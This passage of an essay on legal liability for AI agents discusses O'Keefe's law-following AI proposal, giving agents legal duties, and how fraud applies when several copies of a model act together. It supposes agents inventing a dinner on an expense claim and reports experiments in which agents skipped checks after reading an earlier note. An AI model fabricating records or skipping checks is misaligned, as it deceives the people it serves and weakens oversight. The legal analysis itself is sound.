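*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes a different approach, law-following AI, whose central idea is to design agents that refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for would benefit. If training builds this refusal into the weights, the refusal needs none of the four supports. A new instance would decline to invent a dinner even though it has no record of an earlier one, will end within minutes, has no reputation and owns nothing. It would also decline when nobody was likely to notice, the situation in which the algorithmic corporation is weakest.

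In this respect, the refusal is like a habit and can fail in similar ways. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a single note from an earlier session often led agents to skip checks they would otherwise have made. An agent could also follow every law and still be unreliable, because the law leaves much conduct unregulated. A shopkeeper, for example, may legally announce an end to discounts and then offer them again.

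O'Keefe is mainly concerned that AI agents currently have no law to follow, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. One solution is to treat an agent's act as illegal if it would be illegal for a human. O'Keefe thinks this will become harder to apply as agents copy themselves, erase their own memories and deal with hundreds of people at once. O'Keefe prefers to give agents real legal duties, with or without rights. This could also help victims. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one, and if agents had legal duties, a court could apply the same rule to their operators.

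Counting copies remains a problem here. Suppose one copy at Tally drafts a claim that includes an invented dinner, and a second copy, which has no reason to doubt the draft, submits it. Fraud normally requires someone to make a claim while knowing it is false. Neither copy meets both conditions, because only the copy that drafted the claim had the information that the dinner was invented. O'Keefe suggests that the law may need a new doctrine for deciding when several instances of a model count as the same actor.
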